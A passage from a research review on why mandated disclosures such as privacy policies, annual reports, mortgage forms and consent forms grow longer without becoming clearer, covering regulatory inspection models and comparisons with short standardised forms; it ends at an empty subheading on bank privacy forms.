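Most companies responded to the CCPA by adding a section for Californians. Of the 86 policies that Chen and colleagues read, 67 had at least one. A typical large company's policy may now begin with a general section, followed by a California section that repeats much of it in the CCPA's categories. It may also have a section for Europe with legal bases and rights, and perhaps one for Illinois, which has its own law on biometric data. The same practice can appear two or three times under different names.

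The CCPA doesn't require this arrangement. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) points out that a company could describe its practices once, for all readers, and use the California section only to explain how to opt out. A few companies in Chen and colleagues' sample, including Dropbox and Shopify, put most of the required disclosures in the main text.

Separate sections can also hide information. Brackin examined the policies of 123 major companies in January 2026 and found that 77 seemed to describe at least one practice vaguely in the general part and specifically only in a regional section. For example, a reader in Ohio might find "we share data with partners" in the main text and skip the California section, where the company says that it sells data to advertisers. Brackin used three AI models to sort the passages, and the count falls to 54 when limited to topics for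 which he could check their labels against earlier human work. He also refined the models' instructions on the same policies he then analysed, so both figures are tentative, as he acknowledges. He didn't test whether readers skip sections meant for other places.

*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) counts eighteen other states that have passed online privacy laws. According to *Beyond GDPR* (2026), these laws share a common core that requires companies to disclose the categories of data they collect, their purposes, and people's rights and how to use them. The laws differ on issues such as biometric data, profiling and the right to appeal a refusal. A company that already has a California section has written most of the common disclosures and could extend them to other states with a few extra lines.

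Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after word count for these later laws. Brackin's policies averaged about 4,200 words, almost the same as Wagner's average for March 2021. This is only weak evidence that the new laws haven't made policies much longer, because the two samples contain different companies. California has meanwhile added rules, including requirements for notices on automated decisions.

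Overlapping laws can also produce more documents instead of longer ones. Xian (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, collected the policies of the 2,067 largest US banks, which must follow a federal financial privacy law and may also be subject to the CCPA. About 45% published more than one policy, and these often conflicted. Some banks said in the federal notice that they didn't share data with third parties but disclosed elsewhere that they did. A study that counts the words in one policy per company would miss the additional policies.

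### The opt-out link and the browser signal

The opt-out link that the CCPA requires on home pages adds only a few words, and a visitor can use it without reading the policy.

The CCPA prescribed the text "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", but Hosseini and colleagues found about 60 versions, some differing only in capitalization or abbreviation. The exact wording appeared on 0.6% of home pages in December 2019, 4.1% in July 2020 and 8.8% in January 2023. By then 1.9% used the CPRA's wording, "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information".

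These percentages look bad mainly because the law doesn't apply to most websites. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023 and found that the law probably covered 496 of them. Of those, 349 (70%) had an opt-out link by the end of July. More than 40% of all the sites with a link broke the rules on its wording, position or icon. Most sites with a link also showed it to visitors in the four other states that the researchers tested, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. The link therefore spread beyond California more readily than one might expect from the sections addressed to Californians.

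Opt-out links don't always work. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites a study in which researchers went through the whole opt-out process on 330 websites, and nearly 30% of the requests failed.

People can avoid the links by using Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their data. In principle, this one setting could replace hundreds of separate decisions. Some browsers, such as Brave, send the signal automatically, while Chrome needs an extension. According to *Technical Report* (2025), four states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey) required businesses to honor the signal as of November 2025.

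Aziz and Wilson tested the opt-out signal on 7,896 popular websites in late 2025. About a fifth of the sites they could analyse used one of two standard advertising-industry codes, which record a visitor's choice and pass it on to advertisers. With the signal on, about 47% of these sites recorded the opt-out. An earlier study found that only 15% of sites using the newer code did so in April 2024, so compliance seems to be improving. But 83% of advertisers never received either code from any site and probably had no way of learning about visitors' choices.

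Opting out reduced tracking somewhat. Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit, and compared three ways of opting out, including the browser signal. Depending on the method, 5–7% of sites stopped loading these pixels, 57–64% loaded fewer, and 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because a company can still send data to contractors whose contracts let them use it only on the company's behalf, and outsiders can't see those contracts. The sites' own consent tools limited advertising cookies more effectively than the browser signal did, so Californians who want the most protection still have to opt out one site at a time.

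## Why required content makes policies longer but not clearer

The GDPR and the CCPA each require companies to disclose certain information and to write it in plain language, and companies have responded mostly to the first requirement. One explanation is that regulators can easily spot missing information but can't easily prove that a text is unclear. Ganglmair and colleagues built a mathematical model of this idea and tested it on the German policies they studied. The model can help us work out what would make policies clearer, but the tests support it only weakly, and other causes probably also helped make policies longer.

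### The inspection model

The model is an inspection game between a firm and a regulator. The firm decides whether to follow the rules when it writes its privacy policy, and the regulator decides what to audit. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

A policy that the regulator doesn't challenge is worth $v$ to the firm. The content duty and the plain-language duty each cost $k$ to meet, so a firm that meets both keeps $v - 2k$. If the regulator finds a breach, the firm gets nothing. When the regulator checks for a breach, it detects missing content with probability $\pi_d$ and poor readability with the lower probability $\pi_r$.

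Suppose first that the regulator has enough money to check both duties. A firm that meets only the content duty keeps $v - k$ if the readability check fails, which is worth $(1-\pi_r)(v-k)$ on average. Meeting both duties pays better if

$$v - 2k > (1-\pi_r)(v-k), \quad\text{or}\quad k < \frac{\pi_r}{1+\pi_r}\,v$$

The probability of finding missing content doesn't appear in this threshold, because the firm meets the content duty either way.

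With $v = 100$, $\pi_d = 0.9$ and $\pi_r = 0.6$, the threshold is 37.5. The table shows what the firm can expect to keep when its cost is below the threshold and when it is above. In the last column, the regulator is better at its job, with $\pi_d = 0.95$ and $\pi_r = 0.9$.

| The firm meets | k = 30 | k = 45 | k = 45, better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither duty | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Plain language only | 7 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
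| Content only | 28 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Both duties | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If clear writing costs the firm 30, it lists everything the law requires and makes the text readable. If clear writing costs 45, the firm lists everything required but doesn't make the text readable. Better detection raises the threshold for doing both to 47.4, so the firm with a cost of 45 now does both, even though its cost hasn't fallen.

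Policies should therefore become clearer when officials can check clarity. One way to check it is to require a minimum reading score, as some US states do for insurance contracts. But firms could raise their scores without writing more clearly, for instance by adding full stops.

### When the regulator can check only one duty

A regulator short of money may have to choose which duty to check. If it always checked the same one, firms would neglect the other, so its choice has to be unpredictable. With the original numbers, its best strategy is to check content 40% of the time and readability 60%. Readability gets more of the checks because a readability check is less likely to succeed.

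A firm that meets only one duty can then expect to keep 64% of $v - k$. If each duty costs 30, that is 44.8, more than the 40 it would keep by meeting both. The firm meets both only if each duty costs less than about 26.5. Above that, it meets one, choosing content 60% of the time and plain language 40%.

This differs from the explanation in Ganglmair and colleagues' introduction, that authorities concentrate on what is easy to verify. In the model, doing so would be a mistake by the regulator. They consider this case and point out that firms would respond by meeting only the content duty. That case fits the German evidence better, since there is no sign that many firms chose to write clear but incomplete policies.

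The model assumes that each duty is either met or not, that both cost the same, and that a firm with two breaches loses no more than a firm with one. It also treats the duties as independent, so it ignores the tension between completeness and brevity that the Article 29 Working Party conceded. Audits in the model cost the regulator nothing and never lead to a false accusation. The least realistic assumption is probably that the regulator audits every policy. If it audited one in ten, a firm with a cost of 30 per duty would keep 90.4 by ignoring both duties and only 40 by meeting both. Full compliance would be worthwhile only if each duty cost less than about 5. That may be realistic, because writing a policy is cheap compared with what customer data are worth to many firms.

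The full model is still in a discussion paper, which Ganglmair and colleagues revised in 2024. The book chapter *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) summarises the results without the algebra and adds some new evidence. It reports that, before the GDPR, German policies became easier to read towards the end of the document. Under the GDPR, the text became harder to read after the first quarter and only partly recovered in the last. Firms may have taken more care with the part that most visitors see, or the required disclosures, which tend to come later, may be hard to write clearly.

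### Tests on German firms

The model predicts that a law with both duties will add a lot of content and improve readability a little, and it cannot produce a decline in readability. German firms added a lot of content, but their policies didn't clearly become easier to read. The Flesch score fell slightly, and when Gambato and colleagues tried 33 readability formulas, 22 showed a decline and seven an improvement.

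Many other explanations would also account for more content and little change in readability. Ganglmair and colleagues therefore compared firms. If enforcement matters, readability should decline less at firms that expect more attention from regulators. The researchers had no records of what German authorities inspected, so they used proxies for inspections.

The first was firm size, because large firms are more prominent targets. The German Flesch score fell by about 4.1% at a firm with ten employees and about 3.7% at one with a hundred, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The second was market concentration, on the theory that regulators watch industries with a few dominant firms. Readability also fell a little less in concentrated industries, although in the revised paper this result is significant only at the 10% level. On the Swedish läsbarhetsindex, neither size nor concentration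 made a significant difference.

The revised paper drops the test by firm size and adds one based on the UK data protection regulator's cases before the GDPR. Ganglmair and colleagues assume that German authorities watch the same industries as British ones. In industries with the most UK cases per firm, the Flesch score fell by 3.2%, compared with 4.4% in industries with none. The läsbarhetsindex also improved more in the industries with the most cases, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The middle group did worst on both measures, which is hard to explain if enforcement drives readability.

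The last test uses the budgets of Germany's 16 state data protection authorities, which all enforce the same law. In 2018 these ranged from about €0.20 to €1.50 per resident. The Flesch score fell less for firms in states with bigger budgets, but the difference was again significant only at the 10% level. Going from the lowest budget to the highest would have reduced the decline by about 0.6% of the score, or a fifth of a point. The test found no significant effect on the läsbarhetsindex or the amount of required content.

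Even this probably overstates the evidence. The statistical method treats firms as separate cases, but all firms in a state share one authority, so the sample of about 75,000 firms contains far fewer independent comparisons. The two most extreme states also contradict the prediction. Gambato and colleagues report that readability fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the north-east, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the south-west, yet north-eastern authorities generally have more money per resident than south-western ones.

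The model doesn't clearly predict that bigger regulator budgets make policies more readable. In the worked example, once the regulator can afford to check both duties, a firm with a cost of 30 starts meeting both. But a firm with a cost of 45, which had chosen plain language 40% of the time, then always chooses content. Ganglmair and colleagues also write that bigger budgets could reduce disclosure at high-cost firms, but that can't happen in their model because a firm that faces both checks always meets the content duty.

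They suggest that the results hold for Flesch and not for the läsbarhetsindex because US insurance regulators use Flesch, so firms might expect data protection authorities to use it too. But a ten-person German company is unlikely to have considered American insurance rules when writing its privacy policy. A simpler explanation is that Flesch depends mostly on word length. In states with bigger budgets, words lengthened less than elsewhere, but sentences also shortened less. The same was true at larger firms. If these firms had been trying harder to write clearly, both measures would probably look better.

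### Other explanations for the growth

The strongest evidence for the model is that firms added so much content that an official can check against a list. At least five other causes could have made policies longer or kept them unclear. They can all operate at once, and the jump in 2018 may have a different cause from the growth of the previous twenty years. For each cause, the table lists a result that the others would not obviously produce.

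| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Lawyers drafting against liability | Protective text that no legal list requires, mostly at firms with a lot to lose in court |
| More data practices to describe | Steady growth that follows a firm's own use of data, even without a new law |
| Copied templates | Identical passages and identical mistakes at unrelated firms |
| One text for many jurisdictions | Statements that only another country's law requires |
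| Deliberate vagueness | The vaguest wording about the practices that customers would most dislike |

#### Liability

A privacy policy is a legal document as well as a notice. According to *SoK* (2019), a survey of the forms privacy policies take, only the ordinary written version has legal value, and lawyers use it to check compliance. Under the GDPR, individuals can sue a company for damages, and regulators can act against it too. A cautious lawyer will include a practice that might not need mentioning, and has little reason to delete an old caveat.

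Lawyers adding protective text could help explain why policies rarely get shorter, but it doesn't explain much of the 2018 jump in length. In Germany, the paragraphs that mention items required by the GDPR grew about 2.2-fold, while whole policies grew about twofold. If lawyers had mainly been adding protective text, the required material should have become a smaller share of the total. The software identified required material partly by post-GDPR vocabulary, so it may exaggerate the difference. Large firms, which are more likely to have lawyers, also added only slightly more required content than small ones.

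#### More data practices

Wagner found that policies described a widening range of data practices, which helps explain why they got steadily longer before 2018. But companies can't have doubled their uses of data in the weeks around the GDPR deadline.

In a late 2017 survey, German firms in the information economy, such as software and media companies, rated the importance of personal data to their business from 1 to 5, and industry averages ranged from 2.5 to 5. Estimates by Ganglmair and colleagues imply that required content grew about 2.1-fold in an industry at the bottom of that range and about 2.4-fold in one at the top. Data-heavy firms had more to disclose, but the firms that relied least on personal data also doubled their required content, so most of the growth must have had some other cause.

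#### Templates

Many small firms don't write their own policies. In *Overcoming Language Barriers*, Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026) collected policies from Swiss and EU websites a week before Switzerland's revised privacy law took effect in September 2023, and again a month after. In the later collection, 18.2% of policies from local Swiss sites named the software generator that produced them. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted only policies that named a generator. Across all the sites, the share was about 16% among the less popular ones and 4% among the most popular.

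The copied text sometimes omits rights that the GDPR requires policies to mention. Among policies from the German generator eRecht24, 92.3% contained the same sentence on people's rights, and that sentence leaves out the right to data portability and the right to complain to an authority. eRecht24's checklist had included both since at least 2022, but most of the websites had apparently never updated their text. In SwissAnwalt, the most widely used generator in the sample, users had to tick a box to include people's rights, and fewer than half of the resulting policies mentioned the right to complain. On average, though, policies from generators disclosed more than others did.

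Templates may also explain a German result that Ganglmair and colleagues attribute to the plain-language duty. After the GDPR, Flesch scores improved by about 2% for firms whose policies had been hard to read, but fell by about 10% for firms with readable policies. The researchers argue that the firms with the most work to do made the most progress. But a duty to write plainly shouldn't make clear policies worse. If both groups adopted similar standard text, their scores would converge. The researchers reject a general drift towards the average as an explanation because the gap between the groups was fairly constant over time. However, if many firms adopted standard text in May 2018, the gap would narrow then, without any earlier drift.

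New text reached thousands of firms quickly because they used templates. The templates presumably became longer because their makers were responding to the law.

#### Several jurisdictions

The separate sections for Californians and Europeans show that companies often cover several laws in one document. Switzerland is a good test of how much text this adds, because its revised law gives people much the same rights as the GDPR but doesn't require a policy to list them, and some Swiss sites listed them anyway. Nenadic and colleagues found that the share of policies mentioning the right to data portability rose by 4.8 percentage points more on local Swiss sites than on the EU sites they used for comparison. For the right to complain, the difference was about 4 points. The median Swiss policy grew by about 300 words in six weeks, compared with 14 for the median EU policy. Even after the reform,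 more local Swiss policies mentioned the GDPR (61%) than the Swiss law (41%).

Some of these sites may have wanted to satisfy both laws, while others may have used a generator that included the EU rights by default. Foreign laws don't always have this effect. Ganglmair and colleagues cite Jens Frankenreiter's study of 700 US websites, in which most policies had not been updated for the GDPR. Foreign laws also can't explain much of the growth in Germany, where most of the firms are very small and many probably serve only local customers.

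#### Deliberate vagueness

A company may not want readers to understand its policy. Wagner found that policies increasingly describe sharing data with unnamed third parties. Such vague statements are useful to a company because they are hard to prove false. But the wording alone doesn't reveal intent, because it could equally come from a lawyer who wants to cover future business partners or from a template whose author didn't know who the partners were.

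In the German survey, Flesch readability scores fell after the GDPR by about 6.5% in the industries where personal data mattered least and by about 2.8% where it mattered most. If companies were deliberately using difficult sentences to hide their practices, the larger drop should have been in the industries that depend most on personal data. This is evidence against deliberately obscure sentences, but not against deliberate vagueness, because a vague sentence can get an excellent Flesch score. A better test would compare what companies write with what they do, and check whether the wording is vaguest where they share the most data.

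## Mandated disclosures that grew: mortgage papers, annual reports and consent forms

If regulators find it easier to punish missing content than unclear writing, we would expect other mandated disclosures to grow as well as privacy policies. In the United States, company annual reports, mortgage papers and medical consent forms all got longer, though for partly different reasons. New rules lengthened annual reports, overlapping laws gave mortgage borrowers two sets of forms, and consent forms grew for decades while the list of basic required contents stayed the same.

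### Annual reports

Most companies listed on US exchanges must file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 of these reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report more than doubled in length, from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Sentences repeated word for word within the same report grew from 800 words to almost 3,300 over the same period.

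The Fog index, used here to measure difficulty, adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4. The score is meant to estimate the years of education a reader needs. The median report scored 21.2, enough for a doctorate, so the index is more useful for comparing reports than as a literal requirement. After adjusting for company size, losses and other features, the score rose by 0.022 a year, or about 0.4 over the period (d = 0.3). As with privacy policies, the reports doubled in length but became only a little harder to read.

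Dyer and colleagues then used software that groups text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Of 150 topics, three grew far more than the rest. The median report gained about 4,300 words on the fair value of assets, 2,200 on the company's internal financial controls and 2,100 on risk factors, meaning things that could hurt the business. Each increase followed a new rule. For instance, reports contained almost no text on fair value before 2007, and most of the increase came in 2008, when a new accounting standard became compulsory.

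The researchers also had a large group of companies outside the law for comparison, which the GDPR studies lacked. In 16,038 annual reports from non-US companies, which didn't have to follow the American rules on internal controls and risk factors, they found almost no text on either topic at any time. Text on fair value did grow, but those companies had become subject to a similar accounting standard at about the same time.

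The three topics added about 8,600 words to a report that grew by about 27,000, far less than the "virtually all" of the growth that Dyer and colleagues attribute to them. Even the 15 fastest-growing topics added only 11,300 words in total, and the fifteenth gained just 20. Much of the gap probably arises because the figures are medians, and the medians for each topic don't sum to the median for the whole report. If 40% of companies each write an extra 1,000 words about oil wells, the median for that topic stays at zero even though many reports have become longer. Reports also grew steadily from 1996, so rules that took effect between 2004 and 2008 can't explain much of the early growth.

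New rules therefore clearly explain about a third of the increase, and possibly a lot more. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study. A later paper, *The information content of 10-K file size change*, favours another explanation, that managers use longer reports to obscure bad news. Dyer and colleagues did find that loss-making companies wrote longer reports that were harder to read, but the upward trend remained after they adjusted for losses.

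The number of new requirements was a poor guide to the amount of new text. The US accounting standards board issued 44 pronouncements between 1996 and 2009, and only the one on fair value added much. Companies added text on the three topics even when these mattered little to their business, and that text was often especially generic. Passages on risk factors contained about 14 specific terms, such as names, dates and numbers, per 1,000 words, compared with 54 in text not written mainly to satisfy a particular rule.

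Most of the decline in readability came from the passages on internal controls, which had a Fog score of 26.6. Sentences containing stock phrases made up about 87% of their text. The new text on fair value and risk factors slightly improved the overall score.

### The plain English rule

The SEC had tried to make company documents clearer just before most of these additions. Since October 1998, it has required companies to use plain English in the cover page, summary and risk factors section of a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to potential buyers (SEC, 1998). SEC staff can review a draft and ask for changes before the sale goes ahead, so a company that writes badly risks a delay. In the inspection model's terms, poor readability is easier to detect than under the GDPR and costs the firm more.

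The SEC's plain English rule seems to have worked for a while. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, examined filings from 1994 to 2009 and found that the rule measurably changed how companies wrote both prospectuses and 10-Ks. The rule did not apply to 10-Ks at first (FindLaw, *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning The Plain English Rule*), but the SEC encouraged companies to write all their filings in plain English. Dyer and colleagues likewise found that 10-Ks became easier to read between 1998 and 2000. After that they became harder to read every year until 2013, even though the SEC extended the rule to periodic reports in 2005 (IR Impact, *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?*, 2016).

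Mutual funds produce a summary prospectus, a short account of a fund's strategy and risks. Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, analysed every summary prospectus filed between 2010 and 2020 and found that even these were long and hard to read, and often fell short of the plain English standard.

### Mortgage papers

American mortgage borrowers used to receive two sets of forms because Congress had passed two laws. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required lenders to disclose the cost of credit, and the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 required them to disclose the fees for completing the purchase. Different agencies wrote the forms. A borrower got two forms totaling five pages after applying, and two more totaling five pages at closing, when the loan becomes final.

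In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and told it to combine the existing mortgage disclosure forms. In *13,000 Lessons Learned*, the bureau called the old forms long, complicated and overlapping. It tested drafts in ten rounds of consumer interviews and then commissioned a controlled experiment, which Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes. In May and June 2013, 858 people in 20 places across the country answered questions about fictional loans. Half used the old forms and half used the new ones, and each group included people who had recently had a mortgage and people who hadn't.

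People using the new forms answered 76.2% of the 39 scored questions correctly, compared with 59.3% for the old forms. The gain varied a lot by subject.

| Subject | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 44.4% | 79.6% |
| Monthly payments | 46.1% | 70.9% |
| Closing costs | 66.5% | 72.9% |
| Interest rate | 81.9% | 86.6% |

The scoring slightly favours the new forms, because anyone who got certain questions wrong had to skip the next one and lost that point too. On the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the gap was 14.8 percentage points, still a large improvement. People using the old forms did significantly better on one question, about closing costs. The bureau revised the design and tested it again before issuing the final rule.

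The experiment wasn't fully independent. The CFPB's team wrote the questions and the answer key, and the contractor that ran the experiment had helped throughout the testing process, according to the CFPB's project timeline. Participants worked in a quiet room with nothing else to do, while real borrowers are often in a hurry. The experiment also can't show whether real borrowers choose better loans.

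The new forms aren't much shorter, at eight pages instead of ten (three at application and five at closing). They also contain more information, partly because Dodd-Frank added items such as total interest as a percentage of the loan. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from organising the information better. Lenders began using the new forms in October 2015, 41 years after the second of the two laws.

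### Consent forms

A consent form tells people what a medical study involves and what could go wrong. Albala, Doyle and Appelbaum (2010), in *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research*, examined 215 forms that researchers in one department of a large American medical centre used between 1978 and 2002. The average form grew from less than a page in the 1970s to more than four and a half pages by the mid-1990s. New basic requirements can't explain the growth, because federal regulations had listed the same eight basic elements since 1974.

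The short forms were often misleading. In 1978, more than half of the studies had a consent form that described the risks differently from the research plan sent to the ethics committee. Across the whole period, when the two differed, the form usually understated the risks. The plan for one drug study warned that depressed patients might become suicidal while taking a placebo, but the consent form told them there was no risk. From 1999 onwards, none of the sampled studies had such a discrepancy.

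Albala and colleagues suggest that closer federal oversight, public attention and lawsuits made researchers more careful. This fits the inspection model well, since researchers disclosed more once officials and courts were more likely to notice an omission. Greater scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, because forms kept growing after the discrepancies had disappeared. The evidence comes from a single department, and one person did all the coding.

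British forms grew more slowly. Ennis and Wykes (2016), in *Sense and readability*, collected 522 information sheets from mental health studies between 2003 and 2013. The average length rose 29%, from 1,333 to 1,714 words, while Flesch scores didn't change. Official guidance set no firm limit, saying that a sheet should be "as long as it needs to be". Length also depends on the type of study and the country. The 20 lung cancer forms in The ASCO Post's *Informed Consent Forms for Lung Cancer Clinical Trials May Be a Barrier* averaged 21 pages, whereas *Readability of health research informed consent forms* found a median of only 832 words in Tanzania.

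#### Trials of shorter forms

Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, tested whether shortening a consent form helps people understand it. In a real trial of when to start HIV treatment, they randomly assigned 154 clinics in 21 countries to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. After signing, 4,229 people took a test on the HIV trial.

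The two groups scored almost identically, with a median of 13 out of 16 in each. On the most important question, whether early treatment would be assigned at random, 82.0% answered correctly with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7% against 19.2%), but its readers were no more satisfied overall.

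Removing more than two thirds of the text did no measurable harm, so the extra 4,100 words apparently added little to understanding. But shortening the form didn't help either, and about one person in five still joined without knowing that chance would decide their treatment. Staff explained the study in person at every clinic, which may have mattered more than either form. The two templates also differed by only about one grade level in readability.

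This test and the mortgage experiment measured different things, so their results need not conflict. The mortgage participants were looking up answers in forms they had in front of them, so a better layout directly helped them find facts. The HIV patients were showing what they had understood after a conversation and a signature, and a well-designed document doesn't necessarily help people remember what it says.

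US regulators have kept the long consent form but put a summary in front of it. Since January 2019, consent forms for federally funded research have had to begin with a "concise and focused" section of key information. Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 102 forms and found such a section in 76. These sections averaged 1.3 pages, but 14% left out the main reasons not to join the study.

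Forms with a summary were also longer, averaging 12.6 pages compared with 9.9 for those without. This may be partly because more of them were for drug trials. Still, the summary mostly added text instead of replacing it, and on average it was hardly easier to read than the rest of the form. The short opening notice that Californian officials have proposed for privacy policies could likewise add length without being much easier to read.

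### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument

The best-known case against disclosure laws is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They think mandated disclosure usually fails and that better drafting won't fix it.

Their argument begins with lawmakers' incentives. After a scandal, requiring a new disclosure looks like action and costs the government little, because firms write the text and the public spends time on it. Hardly anyone campaigns against informing people. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, ordered simpler mortgage forms but also added to their contents. Lawmakers' incentives don't fully explain why disclosures grow, though, because researchers and ethics committees can lengthen consent forms without a new law.

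The next premise is that items rarely come off the list. Nobody gains enough from removing a single item to fight for it, and an official who drops a warning may be blamed if something goes wrong. Annual reports mostly fit this premise. Dyer and colleagues looked for topics that had shrunk enough to offset the new ones and found none. Required text can still shrink, but only if someone changes the rule. Text on internal controls fell from 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100 two years later, after a new standard let auditors combine two reports into one.

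Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosures compete for attention. A long document can bury its important points, and people receive too many documents to study them all, even if each were short. If the first claim is right, patients given the concise form in Grady and colleagues' trial should have understood more, but they didn't. That may be because few people in either group read closely, which would support Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general view of readers. The second claim is harder to dispute, since hardly anyone has time to read even the privacy policies they encounter.

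They conclude from these premises that mandates fail to improve people's decisions. They add that mandates can do harm by giving lawmakers an excuse to avoid stronger measures and giving firms a defence when customers complain. The premises about growth are well supported, but the conclusion is more doubtful, and there are several good replies to it.

These cases are selected and may not represent mandated disclosures in general. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concentrate on complicated, unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowing money or choosing a medical treatment. Disclosure may fail for those decisions and still work when people need only one fact, as on a food label. Long documents also attract more complaints and research than short ones, which can make growth look more common than it is.

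The mortgage experiment is evidence that design matters more than Ben-Shahar and Schneider allow. A gain of 17 percentage points is large, and it came from forms that had to cover everything the law required. They could answer that simpler forms don't simplify the decision itself. Even with the new closing form in front of them, people got almost a third of the questions about it wrong.

A disclosure can still help people who never read it. Analysts read annual reports and trade on what they find, so share prices reflect some of that information for everyone. Dyer and colleagues cite research in which more specific risk disclosures led to stronger market reactions and better risk assessments by analysts. Rivals can also use a company's disclosures to compete with it, and journalists can publicize what they find. But this depends on someone having a reason to read and the power to change something.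 Analysts earn money by reading annual reports, while few people are paid to read privacy policies. Poor writing hampers experts too. Dyer and colleagues cite other research which found that markets absorb repetitive or recycled text less efficiently.

Finally, having to disclose something can change how an organization behaves. The passages on internal controls are among the least informative in a 10-K, but managers have to assess their controls before writing about them, and a company that would have to report a weakness has a reason to fix it first. Tests of readers' understanding would not measure this benefit. But much of the benefit comes from the duty to check, which lawmakers could impose without requiring thousands of words about it.

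## Mandated disclosures that stayed short: food labels, bank privacy forms and hygiene grades

Some mandated disclosures have stayed short for decades. Most US banks use a two-page form to explain how they share customers' data, food makers print a small panel of nutrition figures on the packet, and restaurants in Los Angeles post a one-letter hygiene grade in the window. Regulators designed all three formats, which leaves firms little room to add text but doesn't guarantee that the disclosures are useful.

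In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the steps by which disclosure changes how firms behave. People must see the information when they are making a choice, and understand it well enough to choose differently. Firms must then notice the change in their customers' choices and respond by improving what the law is meant to improve. This last step can fail if improving the score is cheaper than improving the product. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the three researchers examined 18 disclosure policies and found that such policies often fail, partly because firms find loopholes.

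### The bank privacy form

Bank privacy notices are the closest comparison to privacy policies, because banks at first wrote them in their own words. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required US financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice every year, starting by July 2001. The notice had to be "clear and conspicuous", but the rules set no format. Hochhauser (2001), in *Lost in the Fine Print*, scored the readability of 60 early notices and found that they were written at a third- or fourth-year college level, although the usual recommendation for the general public is junior high school level.

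Eight federal agencies later reached a similar conclusion in the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). They found that many notices were long and complex, and that customers struggled to compare banks even when their practices were identical. Some banks began their notices with assurances about how much they valued privacy, which drew attention away from what information they shared.

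Congress told federal agencies in 2006 to design a standard privacy form for banks, and they issued it in 2009. It fits on the front and back of one sheet. The main part is a table of up to seven reasons for sharing data, such as marketing by the bank's affiliates (companies under the same ownership). For each reason, the bank states whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit the sharing. Banks pick the types of data from a set menu. They can use the box for "other important information" only for state or foreign privacy law and for an acknowledgement of receipt.

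Banks don't have to use the form, but regulators accept it as meeting the federal notice rules. This "safe harbour" removes much of a lawyer's reason to add protective text. Most of the industry groups and firms that commented still objected to parts of the design. Many thought the form was too simple to describe complicated data sharing accurately, and one worried that it would lead large numbers of customers to opt out.

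The agencies tested a draft of the form in early 2008. *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) reports the results for 1,032 people in five shopping malls. Each person saw notices from fictional banks in one of four styles, chose a bank and explained the choice. The first column of results shows how many people, in the first of two rounds, picked the bank that shared less and gave that as their reason. The second column is the average of two figures, the share of people who found the option to opt out by phone and the share who found the option to opt out on the website.

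| Style of notice | Sound reason for choosing the bank that shares less | Found how to opt out | Length in inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft form with table | 40.6% | 58.2% | 15.5–19.5 |
| Same form with a bulleted list | 21.1% | 59.4% | 15.3–20.0 |
| Typical bank notice | 12.0% | 63.4% | 9.3–17.5 |
| Official sample clauses only | 25.9% | 76.3% | 4.8–9.8 |

The draft form was slightly longer than the typical notice, so brevity can't explain why people understood it better. Replacing a bulleted list with a table almost doubled the share of people with a sound reason. The shortest notice was best for looking up a contact method, which mostly involves scanning the page.

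The first column makes the table look somewhat better because it leaves out people who chose a bank for offering more opt-outs. Those banks did offer more opt-outs, but they also shared more data. Including these people cuts the table's lead over the sample clauses from about 15 percentage points to 7. But Levy and Hastak had a good reason to exclude them. Many had probably mistaken more opt-outs for less sharing, since only 17% of them liked the idea of banks sharing their data with outside companies, compared with 32% of the others who chose a bank that shared more.

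Even with the table, 59% of people didn't give a sound reason of this kind. On the hardest question, which bank would share more after a customer had opted out of everything possible, they gave wrong answers about as often as right ones. People also rated all four styles as equally easy to read and understand, so asking readers whether a notice is clear is a poor way to find out whether they understand it.

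#### What banks did with the form

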